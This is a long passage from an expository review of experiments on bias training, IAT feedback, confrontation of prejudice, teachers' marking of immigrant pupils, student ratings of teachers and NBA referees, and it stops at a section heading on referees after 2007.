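Knowing about a bias seems to be the least effective part of training. Morewedge and colleagues also tested, in both experiments, whether people could recognise biases in written examples. In the first experiment, video viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while game players' rose only from 36 to 59, yet the players' own bias fell more. By the final test, the two groups knew about the same amount, but the players were still less biased. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found no clear relation between people's previous knowledge of biases and their scores before training, although their sample was too small to exclude a modest one.

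Personal feedback is a plausible reason for the games' advantage, but the experiments don't isolate it. The games also taught rules of logic and statistics that the videos didn't, and took twice as long. Half of the players in the first experiment completed only the first of three rounds, and their overall bias fell by about as much as the other players'. Either a little feedback is enough, or something else in the game was responsible. Feedback also made no visible difference for anchoring.

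The best direct evidence is for giving people a replacement procedure. The death penalty experiment compared a procedure with a plain request to be fair, and the procedure worked better. The videos, the games and the software workshop all taught procedures too, so their success doesn't show that information alone is enough. In Scopelliti and colleagues' experiment, an article on the fundamental attribution error reduced errors, but even that article told readers to pay attention to people's situations.

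To separate the effects of procedure, feedback and knowledge, researchers would have to teach some people a procedure without mentioning any bias, give others only their own scores, and follow both groups for months. Until then, the most reasonable reading is that the procedure accounts for most of the benefit, feedback probably adds some for certain biases, and knowledge mainly helps people recognise when to use the procedure. An organisation could rely less on people recognising this by making the procedure part of the decision, for example by requiring a written case against the preferred option before anyone approves it.

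## Laboratory experiments that confront people with their own prejudice

People who learn that they treated someone worse because of race or sexual orientation can feel guilty, which may help them change, or defensive, which probably won't. Psychologists have created this situation in the laboratory to see what people do next.

### Guilt as a brake

The psychologist Margo Monteith argues that guilt can help people who already want to be unprejudiced. When these people notice that they have responded in a way that breaks their own standards, they stop, feel guilty, and think back over what happened. Whatever was present at the time becomes associated with the guilt. Monteith calls these reminders "cues for control" because meeting one again makes the person hesitate long enough to respond differently.

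In *Self-Regulation of Prejudiced Responses*, Monteith (1993) studied how people reacted to having rejected a law school applicant because of his sexual orientation. Doing so violated the standards of both low-prejudice and high-prejudice participants, but low-prejudice participants fell further short of theirs and were more bothered by it, and only they felt bad about themselves. More than half of their thoughts about themselves were about such lapses. Compared with low-prejudice participants who hadn't had the experience, they also spent longer reading an essay and better remembered the part explaining why such lapses happen.

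Confronting people with their own prejudice mainly affected those who already disapproved of that prejudice. The experiment measured participants' feelings, thoughts and attention, so it does not show that they would have judged the next gay applicant more fairly.

Monteith, Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues (2002), in *Putting the Brakes on Prejudice*, came closer to measuring conduct. In the last of their four experiments, participants had an experience that could establish cues for control. When the cues appeared later in a different task, participants hesitated and gave less racially biased responses. In a grant summary on Grantome, Monteith predicted that the hesitation would become automatic with practice, a prediction that would take far longer than a laboratory session to test.

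Outside the laboratory, people often learn that a response was prejudiced when someone objects to it. Rutgers' *Researchers examine the power of confronting biased statements* describes an experiment in which 161 White students looked at photos of White and Black people. Three photos of Black men came with descriptions such as "This man spends a lot of time behind bars", which could mean a prisoner or a bartender. In two of the studies, White people who were confronted for stereotyping Black people later made fewer negative remarks about Latinos and women as well.

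*Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood and colleagues, 2025) combined the research on such confrontations. According to Simply Psychology's summary of the same title, the effect of confrontation remained after correcting for publication bias. It also didn't depend much on whether the confrontation was public or whether the person objecting belonged to the group concerned. These results are fairly encouraging, although people who have just been confronted may simply be choosing their words more carefully.

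### What people do with IAT feedback

A student confronted about a remark can look back at it, but a score on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) is easier to dispute. A single score is also too imprecise to diagnose anyone. Researchers who study reactions to the scores usually avoid this problem by giving people a result prepared in advance, so differences in how people react can't come from differences in the feedback.

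Some people feel guilty when confronted with their own prejudice. Fourie, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2012), in *Real-Time Elicitation of Moral Emotions Using a Prejudice Paradigm*, produced this guilt in 46 low-prejudice women. In *A Dynamic Model of Guilt* (2007), White participants received false feedback that they had responded negatively to Black faces. Those who felt guiltier later showed more interest in reducing their prejudice when they had an opportunity to do so, though this interest is only an intention.

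Others question the test. In four experiments by Vitriol and Moskowitz, White Americans took a race IAT, received feedback on their results, and rated how credible, objective, valid and useful the test was. The researchers counted low ratings as defensiveness. Before the feedback, some participants read that unconscious racial bias is common, doesn't reflect deep-rooted bigotry, and can be controlled once a person is aware of it. The table gives average defensiveness on a scale from 1 to 7.

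| Experiment | No feedback | Feedback only | Message, then feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 3.82 | 5.18 | 4.29 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 5.37 | 5.01 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 5.31 | 4.88 |

Across the experiments, feedback alone increased defensiveness by 0.79 standard deviations, and the message reduced that increase by about a third (0.27). People who had read the message also rated themselves as more biased, and the difference remained six months later among the 183 people who answered a follow-up survey (4.00 versus 3.56 out of 7).

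It is unclear whether these people learned anything true about themselves. The feedback was false, and the researchers told everyone so at the end of the original session, which makes a rating six months later a questionable measure of self-knowledge. In the first two experiments, the researchers had also exaggerated the evidence for the test, so a participant who doubted it because they knew the literature would have counted as defensive. The participants' real IAT scores were almost unrelated to how biased they said they were (correlations from −0.02 to 0.06). Vitriol and Moskowitz acknowledge that they didn't measure behaviour.

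Rothman, Vitriol and Moskowitz (2022), in *Internal conflict and prejudice-regulation*, studied how people feel when they get feedback about their own prejudice. They scored mixed feelings as (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P and N are the strengths of a person's positive and negative feelings. Someone with 5 for both scores 5, while someone with 6 and 2 scores 0. In two samples with 507 White Americans, the feedback increased defensiveness by 39% of the scale among people with low mixed-feelings scores and by 25% among those with high scores.

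The researchers measured people's feelings after the feedback but didn't try to change them. Mixed feelings may make people more open to criticism, as Rothman and colleagues think, but believing the feedback may also have added guilt to people's good mood and so caused the mixed feelings. Negative feelings alone also went with less defensiveness, which fits Monteith's account about as well. Again, the outcomes were people's opinions of the test and of themselves.

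People are also more critical of evidence against themselves. *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups* cites earlier research finding that people consider a favourable IAT result more valid when it is their own than when it is someone else's.

### A lower bar or a poorer eye

Experiments that measure decisions have to distinguish bias, which is accepting candidates from one group on weaker evidence, from low sensitivity, which is being poor at telling good candidates from bad ones.

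Suppose an assessor gives strong candidates 70 points on average and weak ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10 around each average. The assessor accepts less attractive candidates who score above 65 and attractive ones who score above 62. Sensitivity is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, here 10/10 = 1. The criterion is the cutoff score minus the midpoint between the averages (65), divided by the standard deviation, so it is 0 for less attractive candidates and −0.3 for attractive ones. The bias is the difference between the two criteria, here 0.3.

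The table shows how many candidates out of 100 of each kind the assessor would accept. In the second row, the passing score is 65 for everyone. In the third, the assessor uses the two separate passing scores again but tells strong candidates from weak ones more accurately, giving strong candidates 71 on average and weak ones 59.

| Assessor | Attractive, strong | Attractive, weak | Less attractive, strong | Less attractive, weak | Mistakes | Extra attractive candidates accepted |
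|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bars | 79 | 42 | 69 | 31 | 125 | 21 |
| One bar | 69 | 31 | 69 | 31 | 124 | 0 |
| Two bars, better eye | 82 | 38 | 73 | 27 | 110 | 20 |

Applying the same standard to everyone removes the advantage of being attractive but hardly changes the number of mistakes, whereas judging more accurately prevents 15 mistakes but leaves nearly all of the advantage.

Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022), in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, compared six remedies in two experiments with 6,292 people. In the Judgment Bias Task, participants evaluated 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each profile had two grade averages, the quality of a recommendation letter, an interview score and a photo. Without any remedy, people held attractive applicants to a lower standard, but 83% in one experiment and 77% in the other said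 they had treated more and less attractive applicants equally.

The next table shows how each remedy changed bias and sensitivity, in standard deviations, compared with no remedy. It lists the first experiment's results before the second's.

| Remedy | Change in bias | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| If-then plan to ignore faces | −0.24, −0.19 | 0.03, 0.04 |
| Four-second delay before answering | −0.01, 0.07 | 0.21, 0.33 |
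| Short lesson on confirmation bias | −0.10, −0.12 | 0.08, 0.05 |
| Writing down the criteria beforehand | −0.08, −0.10 | 0.01, 0.08 |
| Charity donation for high accuracy | 0.03, −0.07 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| Warning that researchers would check for errors | 0.03, 0.00 | −0.02, −0.03 |

Only the if-then plan reliably reduced bias. Such a plan links a situation to a response in advance. Earlier researchers used the plan "If I see a person, then I will ignore his race!" in a shooting task. If-then plans work a little like Monteith's cues for control, but people can make them without first doing something they regret. The plan eliminated measurable bias in the first experiment and reduced it by about half in the second. Ignoring a photo beside a list of grades is much easier than ignoring the face of someone across a table.

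Only the delay reliably improved sensitivity. Axt and colleagues count this as a reduction in discrimination, because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer occasions to show favouritism. The worked example suggests that this overstates the benefit. If people kept the bars for acceptance used by participants without a remedy in the second experiment, the measured rise in sensitivity would cut the attractive applicants' lead in acceptance from about 5.6 percentage points to 5.4. The delay is useful for improving accuracy but does little to reduce bias.

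The warning, a form of accountability, had neither effect. The participants were online and had little to lose, so a manager who has to defend real decisions to a boss may respond differently.

Of the six remedies tested, the lesson on confirmation bias is the closest to a general awareness message. Neither experiment found that it had a significant effect, but pooling them gives a reduction in bias of about 0.11 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.20). The lesson may have helped slightly, about half as much as the if-then plan, but with six remedies, one could appear this effective by chance.

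Axt and colleagues had also described the remedies to 902 other people and asked which would work. Fewer than 1% picked only the if-then plan and the delay. Writing down the criteria was the most popular choice, and only about a quarter to a third expected the delay to help. So people who notice a bias in themselves and want to correct it may still choose a method that doesn't work.

### Naming the bias

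In *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (2019), Axt, Casola and Nosek used the same kind of task, but the applicants differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Across seven experiments with more than 7,000 people, asking participants to avoid one of these biases reduced it slightly (a correlation of about 0.10 between the request and the bias) and left the other almost unchanged. Telling people to watch for bias in general, or for a long list of biases, didn't reliably reduce bias.

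This result counts against training that covers "unconscious bias" as a whole. It also seems to conflict with the confrontation experiments, in which an objection to one stereotype reduced stereotyped remarks about other groups. Perhaps a personal reproach makes people want to appear fair to everyone, while an instruction about attractive faces only gives them one bias to watch for. Stereotyped remarks are also easier to notice than a slightly lower standard applied to some people.

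### When awareness makes things worse

Telling people that everybody is biased makes the news less upsetting, but it may also suggest that bias is acceptable. Michelle Duguid and Melissa Thomas-Hunt tested this in 2015. People who read that stereotyping is very common expressed more stereotypes than people who read that it is rare. Working professionals who got the "very common" message were less willing to work with someone who violated a stereotype. In a competitive task, people who got that message treated their opponents in more stereotyped ways. Only the competitive task measured behavior rather than opinions or intentions. A message that most people try to overcome their stereotypes didn't have these effects.

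The result recurred across their own experiments, but independent replications are scarce, so it is a plausible risk of training, not an established one. Vitriol and Moskowitz also told participants that bias is common, but they didn't measure stereotyping, so their results can't show whether softening the feedback has this effect.

A second worry is that people who have shown they are fair may then feel free to be less fair. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements. These people were then more willing to say that a job in a stereotypically male field would suit a man better. Monin and Miller called the effect moral credentials. A manager who has just taken a course on bias might feel similarly entitled to trust their instincts.

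The evidence for this has weakened. In 2015 Irene Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing, the wider idea that good deeds free people to do bad ones, and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected the literature for publication bias and estimated the effect at about 0.18 with one method and roughly zero with another.

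Feeling objective may do harm too. In 2007 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked some people about their own objectivity, which most rated highly, before they assessed a male or female applicant for a factory job. Feeling objective increased discrimination against the woman among people who held gender stereotypes or had just been reminded of them. A possible explanation is that people who feel objective treat whatever comes to mind as fact. That would lend some support to Frantz's worry about asking oneself whether one is being fair.

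This experiment also has few direct replications. The closest large comparison is the remedy Axt and colleagues called a commitment to objectivity, in which people wrote down their criteria. If feeling objective strongly increased bias, the roughly 850 people who did this should have favoured attractive applicants more than usual, but if anything they favoured them slightly less. However, writing down criteria also gives people a standard to follow, which could have offset some harm from feeling objective.

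### When the scores are already biased

Ignoring candidates' faces helps when the bias comes from the assessor's own reaction to them. If someone else's bias has already affected the scores, ignoring a candidate's group doesn't correct the error. Suppose interviewers give men 5 points too many, and a woman scores 68 and a man 71. A manager who doesn't know their genders hires the man, while one who knows can correct his score to 66 and hire the woman, who is the better candidate.

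In *Bias is not color blind* (2025), which included three experiments with 3,621 participants, Hagai Rabinovitch and colleagues tested whether people correct for a bias they have been told about. According to the Amsterdam School of Economics, where they work, professional hiring managers learned that gender or race had distorted interview scores, and how to correct the scores if they knew a candidate's gender or race. They then chose whether to see this information. More than half chose not to, although they knew that this would make their decision less fair and less accurate. When the distortion came from something neutral, such as the time of the interview, most chose to see that information and corrected for it.

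These managers knew that the scores were biased, in which direction, and what to do about it, which is nearly everything the mental contamination model requires. They held back mostly because they feared looking prejudiced. The fear was realistic, since job seekers thought worse of a manager who looked up candidates' gender than of one who looked up the time of the interview.

The researchers also told the managers how to correct the scores, which real managers rarely know. Someone who only suspects a bias could easily correct too much. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. An employer who finds that an interview produces distorted scores would often do better to fix the interview than to adjust the scores.

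## Field experiments that reveal bias to teachers and students

Schools and universities are good places to test whether telling people about their bias changes real decisions. Teachers' marks affect real students, and researchers can sometimes compare them with marks from someone who didn't know whose work it was. In most laboratory studies, people judge invented applicants and lose nothing by judging badly.

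### Marking with and without a name

Suppose an Italian pupil and an immigrant pupil get the same score on a national test marked blind, by someone who doesn't know who wrote it. Their own teacher gives the Italian pupil 7 and the immigrant pupil 6.9. One such pair isn't evidence of bias. Across thousands of pupils, however, the average difference in teachers' marks between Italian and immigrant pupils with equal test scores is an estimate of bias. This is an adjusted gap, the difference in outcomes between groups that remains after researchers account for relevant measured differences.

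*Revealing Stereotypes* (Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, 2024) compared the marks of immigrant and Italian pupils in the last year of middle school in northern Italy. Teachers there give marks from 3 to 10, and 6 is a pass. Immigrant pupils, defined as those without Italian citizenship, got marks 0.097 points lower than Italian pupils with the same test score and teacher. The gap was 0.18 points among pupils who did well on the test and 0.06 among those who did badly. Teachers give so many weaker pupils exactly 6 that any bias would be hard to see in their marks.

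The 0.097 gap may not all be bias. Teachers also hear pupils speak and see how they behave in class, which the national test doesn't measure. Noise in the test can create a gap too. If immigrant pupils do worse on average, an immigrant with a high test score is slightly more likely than an Italian with the same score to have scored above their true level by luck. For example, if immigrants' true performance is 0.6 points lower on average and the test has a reliability of 0.85, unbiased teachers would still produce a gap of about 0.09 (0.15 × 0.6).

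Alesina and colleagues compared teachers' marking with their scores on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) that paired Italian and immigrant names with words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". Teachers with higher scores gave lower marks to immigrants who had done well on the national test, but marked Italians about the same as other teachers did. Noise in the national test wouldn't produce that pattern, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. Among strong pupils, the gap between Italians' and immigrants' marks grew by 0.14 points for each extra point on the IAT, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.30, which includes zero.

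The same method could in principle give each teacher a personal bias figure from their own marks:

(Italians' teacher marks − Italians' blind marks) − (immigrants' teacher marks − immigrants' blind marks)

When both kinds of mark are on a common scale, a positive result means the teacher favours Italians. But many teachers have few immigrant pupils, so one child's bad day can change the figure a lot. The researchers gave teachers their IAT scores instead.

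### Scores sent before or after marking

In autumn 2016 the researchers invited 145 schools in Milan, Turin and three other cities to join a survey about how teachers influence the choice of high school. They left immigrants out of the title so that teachers' views on immigration wouldn't affect who took part, and 102 schools accepted. The experiment covered 533 maths and literature teachers at the 65 schools that completed the survey before the January marks were due.

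Each teacher took two IATs, one with boys' names and one with girls'. More than 80% accepted an offer to receive their scores by email. The email gave both scores, described each association as slight, moderate or strong, and warned that the test measured attitudes, not behaviour. Teachers at randomly chosen schools got the emails before settling the January marks, and teachers at the other schools got them within two weeks afterwards.

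These marks are mostly averages of earlier written and oral marks, but the teacher decides whether to round up or down. The researchers took the marks from official records, and the teachers didn't know anyone would look at them. The teachers were therefore unlikely to be trying to please the researchers, which is a problem in many experiments on prejudice.

Immigrants' marks averaged about 0.7 points below Italians' in the schools that got their scores late. The gap was 0.35 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, smaller in the schools that got them early (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57 points), where immigrants' marks were about 0.2 points higher and Italians' about 0.15 lower. Early feedback also reduced immigrants' chance of failing by 5 or 6 percentage points, from 22%, but did not clearly change Italians' chance.

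It is less clear that the teachers learned anything accurate about themselves. Their two IAT scores correlated at only 0.28, although they took the tests one after the other. Alesina and colleagues defend the feedback by pointing out that 76% of teachers got a consistent message, biased on both tests or on neither. But two unrelated tests would agree about 74% of the time, because about 84% of single tests would count as biased. This assumes that "biased" means a score above 0.15, where "slight" bias begins, and that scores follow a bell curve.

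An inaccurate message can still change behaviour, and the random assignment makes it likely that this one did. But no group received a general reminder about bias without a score, so the teachers may have responded to their own results, or simply to an email about immigrants that arrived just before they had to decide how to round. Teachers with higher scores seemed to respond more, but the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence of this.

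A teacher's stated views made a much clearer difference, according to Alesina and colleagues' online appendix (2023). About 60% of the teachers said that immigrants and Italians should have equal access to jobs. Feedback narrowed the gap by about 0.53 points among these teachers but not at all among the rest. This fits Monteith's finding that evidence of one's own prejudice mainly affects people who already disapprove of prejudice.

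All the teachers had been offered their scores by mid-February, so after that the researchers had no comparison group and could not measure how long the effect lasted.

### Did the teachers overcorrect?

Alesina and colleagues argue that the 0.35-point correction isn't necessarily a large overcorrection for the 0.1-point bias, because the two numbers come from different times of year and aren't comparable. They estimated the bias from marks in June, when pupils take the national test, and the experiment changed marks in January.

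Teachers mark differently in the two terms. A fail in January is only a warning, but pupils who fail more than one subject in June may have to repeat the year. In January 21% of pupils fail maths, literature or both, compared with 2% in June. Because teachers rarely give marks below 6 in June, a bias that would turn a 6 into a 5 in January may not show up in the June marks. The bias in January could therefore be larger than 0.1.

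To put the numbers on the same scale, the researchers replaced each January mark with the average June mark of pupils who had started from it. They calculated these averages separately for Italians and immigrants, using the schools with late feedback. If immigrants with a 5 in January averaged 5.8 in June, every immigrant's 5 would become 5.8. With this conversion, the effect of feedback shrank from 0.35 points to 0.23.

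That is still more than twice the estimated bias of 0.097 points. The difference is 0.13 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.27 if the two estimates are independent. So the teachers may have corrected by roughly the right amount, but the best guess is that they overcorrected. If part of the 0.097 comes from noise in the national test, the bias was smaller and they overcorrected by more.

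The conversion is imperfect because it can't recover a January bias that doesn't show in the June marks. Nobody measured bias and correction in the same term, which would have required a blind test in January.

The fall in Italians' marks also matters for fairness. In a typical class of 22, with 4 immigrants and 18 Italians, the immigrants would gain a total of 0.8 points and the Italians would lose 2.7. That could be fair if teachers had been marking Italians too generously. The comparison with blind marks doesn't establish whether they had, because it reveals a gap between the groups but not whose marks were wrong. Alesina and colleagues warn that feedback may lead teachers who have stereotypes but mark fairly to start favouring immigrants.

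### Adding a personal score to a general message

Their second experiment tested whether telling teachers their own scores has more effect than a general message about bias. In the winter of 2020–21, 179 teachers took an IAT online and guessed how biased their result would be. About half then got an email saying that everyone has biases and that teachers should keep theirs from affecting pupils. The rest got the same text and their own score.

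Three weeks later, 146 of the teachers marked ten short answers. The researchers had randomly put immigrant names on four and Italian names on six. Random assignment avoids the trouble with blind tests because it makes the quality of the work equal on average, so a fair teacher should give both groups the same average mark.

The personal score changed immigrants' relative marks by only 0.02 points on average, although the 95% interval, from −0.22 to 0.26, includes meaningful effects in either direction. Alesina and colleagues conclude that the two messages work about equally well on average. But every teacher got the general message, so it's also possible that neither message had any effect.

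Teachers differed in a way the averages don't show. The table shows how many more points immigrants got than Italians for answers of the same quality, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Teacher's IAT result | General message only | General message and own score |
|---|---|---|
| None or slight | +0.40 | −0.08 |
| Moderate or strong | +0.04 | +0.18 |

In the table, teachers with moderate or strong bias scores marked almost fairly after the general message alone, and learning their scores made them favour immigrants a little. The change was larger among teachers with low scores, who favoured immigrants by 0.40 points after the general message alone but marked about fairly if they also learned that they had little or no bias. The researchers emphasise that strongly biased teachers responded to their own scores and not to the general message, but these results suggest a less favourable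 interpretation.

The flexible correction model would predict this, because people who get a reassuring score see no need to adjust. The result also suggests that a general message can make people who weren't biased overcorrect. The evidence is thin, because only about 28 of the 146 teachers had low scores, and they might have favoured immigrants without any message.

The results for personal feedback are better among teachers with high scores. When the researchers used exact scores instead of two categories, teachers with a score of 1 (well above the average of 0.70) treated the groups equally after the general message alone. Those who also received their own score favoured immigrants by about 0.26 points, so they responded more strongly but again went beyond equal marks.

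About 80% of the teachers had expected a milder result than they got, and these teachers accounted for the response to personal scores. Surprise may make feedback work, but 94% of teachers with moderate or strong scores were surprised, so the data can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of a high score. Surprise also doesn't necessarily mean that teachers misjudged their own reactions, since a teacher can sense some unease about immigrant pupils without knowing that psychologists call a score of 0.35 "moderate".

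### Messages to students who rate their teachers

Universities use student ratings when deciding which teachers to promote, and in several countries women get lower ratings than men for teaching of similar quality. Ratings are convenient for testing the effect of a message about bias, because thousands of students make the same kind of judgement within a few weeks and emailing them costs nothing.

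In *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (2019), Peterson and colleagues tested a warning about bias in two introductory courses at Iowa State University. They put a short text above the rating form saying that students systematically rate women and teachers of colour lower, often without intending to, and asking students to resist stereotypes. Women's ratings rose. However, Pacific Standard's *How to Combat Gender Bias in Teacher Evaluations* reported that this result came from only two women, so it may depend on something particular to them or their classes.

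When Genetin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more students at Ohio State University in 2022, the same text had no clear effect. A different message, which reminded students how much the ratings matter to teachers' careers, slightly raised the scores of women from ethnic minorities but not those of other women.

Boring and Philippe (2021), in *Reducing discrimination in the field*, compared a plain appeal with one that included evidence. They worked with a French university whose seven campuses, each in a different city, teach the same compulsory first-year courses. About a week into the rating period, the university's gender equality officer emailed half of the students on five campuses and none on the other two. The email asked students not to let a teacher's gender, age or ethnicity influence their ratings. On two of the five campuses, it also described how earlier students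 at the university had rated their teachers: for the same exam results, a woman had a 30% chance of an "excellent" rating from students of either sex, while a man had a 33% chance from female students and 42% from male ones.

Students had already submitted roughly a fifth of the ratings when the emails went out, so the researchers could compare how ratings of women changed on each group of campuses. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between campuses. The plain appeal had no clear effect. The email with figures raised ratings of women by 0.30 points on a four-point scale (95% interval 0.08 to 0.52) and left ratings of men about the same. Most of the change came from male students, whose average rating of women rose from 2.89 to 3.20.

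Students on those two campuses who hadn't received the email changed their ratings just as much, apparently because it was widely discussed. One student remembered a long debate among friends. Women's ratings were still higher in the spring, when the students were rating mostly different teachers. Both results suggest that students had learned something and weren't just following an instruction. But the email might have less effect at a university where nobody discusses it.

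On the two campuses that got the figures, the gap between men's and women's ratings fell from 0.19 to 0.10. The estimated effect is larger, at 0.30, partly because the gap grew by 0.11 on the two campuses without emails. The gap had grown by a similar amount on the treated campuses the year before, which makes the comparison more believable, but comparing two campuses with two others still provides weak evidence.

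The plain appeal also didn't have a fair chance to work because, as Boring and Philippe acknowledge, the campuses that received it had no clear gender gap beforehand, which left little for students to correct. Their experiment is decent evidence that giving students local figures can help, but much weaker evidence that a plain appeal can't.

A later experiment in Spain got nearly the opposite result. Ayllón and Zamora (2025), in *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching*, randomly divided all 14,164 students at the University of Girona into three groups. One group got a link to a one-minute video about implicit bias in general. Another got a video about how women receive lower ratings for equally good teaching, often from male students. The third got neither. The table shows how each video changed average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

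| Who rated whom | Implicit bias video | Gender bias video |
|---|---|---|
| Male students, male teachers | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Male students, female teachers | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Female students, male teachers | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Female students, female teachers | −0.01 | +0.01 |

After the general video, students of both sexes rated men slightly lower. Ayllón and Zamora count this as a success because it narrowed the gap between men's and women's ratings, which had been about 0.05 points in earlier terms. The gender bias video seems to have backfired, because male students who got it rated women 0.13 points lower than other male students did. The drop was concentrated in nursing and in education and psychology, where men are a small minority. The researchers think these students felt accused by the video and reacted against it.

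The general video lowered men's ratings by 0.069 points and women's by 0.027, so it narrowed the gap by only about 0.04, which could be due to chance. Each student rated about eight teachers, and the main analysis treats those ratings as independent, although a student in a bad mood may mark all eight down. Ignoring this makes both findings seem more certain than they are.

The researchers sent video links to 9,433 students but counted only 1,238 views. If every view came from a different student who went on to rate teachers, 40% of the students in the two video groups who filled in the form had seen their video. In that case, to lower the average by 0.13 points, the gender bias video would have had to lower the ratings of the male students who watched it by about 0.3 points. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for a one-minute video of text and icons.

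Naming male students as the source of the problem can't be enough to cause a backlash, because the French email also did this and male students responded well. One difference is that the French students read figures about their own university, whereas the Spanish video referred vaguely to "the academic literature". Students can more easily dismiss a claim about men in general than a chart of how earlier students at their own university rated their teachers. Filling in the form was also compulsory in France but voluntary in Spain. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so a university that copies any of these messages should check its own ratings afterwards.

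### When the bias is about oneself

Teachers who learn that they associate immigrants with laziness can treat immigrants better, but it is less clear what a young woman should do when she learns that she associates science with men.

In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Owen and Rury (2026) gave 876 undergraduates at a selective public university in the American Midwest an Implicit Association Test (IAT) that paired men and women with the humanities and with STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Women whose scores showed a one standard deviation stronger association of STEM with men were 11 or 12 percentage points less likely to plan a STEM degree.

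The researchers randomly chose which students received their results. In the feedback, they described the student's association and its strength, explained that the test doesn't measure behaviour, and said that awareness might help students choose their studies "without the influence of unconscious stereotypes". They sent the feedback again in November, just before students registered for spring courses, and then looked up which courses the students took. Owen and Rury predicted in the trial's registration, *Gender-STEM Stereotypes and College Major Choice* (2024), that feedback would help close the gender gap.

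The feedback seems to have widened the gap between men and women in STEM course-taking. Men who were due to get feedback were 8.6 percentage points more likely than other men to take a STEM course in the spring, and took about a third of a course more on average. Women, whom the researchers grouped with a small number of non-binary students, were 5.4 points less likely to take one, though that difference could be due to chance. Among Black, Hispanic and Native American women, the fall was much larger, at 17.6 points. According to a summary of *Making the Implicit Explicit* by Christina Claiborne, participation also fell sharply among women from families earning under $100,000 and by 10.6 points among women with lower maths scores. Women with higher maths scores took more STEM courses than before.

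These subgroups are small. If minority students made up the same share of the women as of the whole sample, the 17.6-point fall is based on about 125 people, including both those who got feedback and those who didn't. The researchers also divided the sample in several ways, which makes a striking difference more likely to appear by chance. The results therefore suggest that the feedback didn't help women overall, with a worrying sign that it harmed some of them.

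Owen and Rury attribute the pattern to stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a stereotype about their group makes them do worse or feel out of place. Men may benefit from being reminded that others see science as a male field. Minority men had the largest gains, perhaps because the message drew attention to their sex and away from their race. The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence is weak. In the STEM courses for which marks were available, women who got feedback scored 2.5 to 3 points lower on later exams, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

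The effects also didn't depend on a student's IAT result. Women who learned that they had no stereotype responded much like those who learned that they had a strong one. The reminder that such stereotypes exist therefore seems to have mattered more than the personal result.

News of a bias towards others may be easier to act on than news of a bias about oneself, which could explain why people respond to them so differently. A teacher who accepts the news knows who is at a disadvantage and can round up a mark without losing anything himself. His own ability isn't in question. A student can't know how much she would like physics if she had never met the stereotype. If she chooses literature, the reason might be the bias or simply her taste. In terms of the mental contamination model, she may want to correct for the bias but not know how large its influence is, or whether it has any.

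Students can also interpret the same feedback differently. A confident student who is told "You associate science with men" may see the stereotype as an obstacle to ignore, while one who already doubts that she belongs may take it as confirmation. That would explain why women with high maths scores responded well and women with low ones didn't. The men's response is harder to explain as an attempt to correct for bias, because a man who wanted to offset the stereotype would, if anything, reconsider the humanities.

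An Italian experiment complicates this account. In *Stereotypes, Awareness, and STEM Major Choice*, De Paola, Ordine and Rose (2025) gave IAT feedback to a random subset of 566 students in their last year of high school. Women who got feedback were more likely to choose STEM, and men with strong stereotypes were less likely to, so both moved away from the stereotype. Owen and Rury object that the main analysis covers only 252 students, who may not be typical of the rest, and relies on self-reports instead of university records.

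If both results are right, timing may matter. The Italian students hadn't yet started university, while the Americans were already taking large introductory courses, where some were struggling. Alternatively, one of the results may be a fluke, and it would be hard to tell which with samples of this size.

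## Referees and umpires after public exposure of bias

Unlike the Italian teachers, who learned their scores from a private email, referees in the National Basketball Association (NBA) were the subject of a front-page *New York Times* story in May 2007, which reported that economists had found racial bias in their decisions. The league publishes statistics for every game, so researchers could check afterwards whether the referees' decisions had changed.

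### Measuring bias from the makeup of a crew

Three referees officiate each NBA game. In *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, Price and Wolfers (2007) compared how many fouls were called on Black and White players by crews with different numbers of White referees, counting everyone who didn't appear Black as White. White players are more often centres and are called for more fouls for that reason, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. But the league assigns crews without considering the teams, so players' roles and habits should be the same on average under every crew. If referees are unbiased, the gap between White and Black players' fouls should also be the same.

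*Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) compares foul rates in the 2003–2006 seasons by the race of players and referees. When all three referees were Black, White players averaged 5.13 fouls per 48 minutes (the length of a game) and Black players 4.40, a gap of 0.73. When all three were White, White players averaged 4.67 and Black players 4.23, a gap of 0.44. The 0.29 difference between these gaps is a rough estimate of own-race bias, before any adjustment for individual players and referees.

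The method can't show which referees are responsible, because the league's statistics don't record which of the three referees called a foul. White referees may be lenient towards White players, or Black referees may be hard on them.

In data from 1991 to 2004, Price and Wolfers estimated the bias at between 0.12 and 0.21 fouls per 48 minutes, depending on what they adjusted for. For a player who plays 30 minutes a game, a bias of 0.18 is about one foul every nine games. No referee could notice that in their own work, although few people get more feedback. An observer attends every game and reviews video clips with the crew afterwards, and the league's ratings decide who gets the well-paid playoff games. Reviewing individual calls can catch mistakes but won't reveal a bias this small.

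### Before and after May 2007

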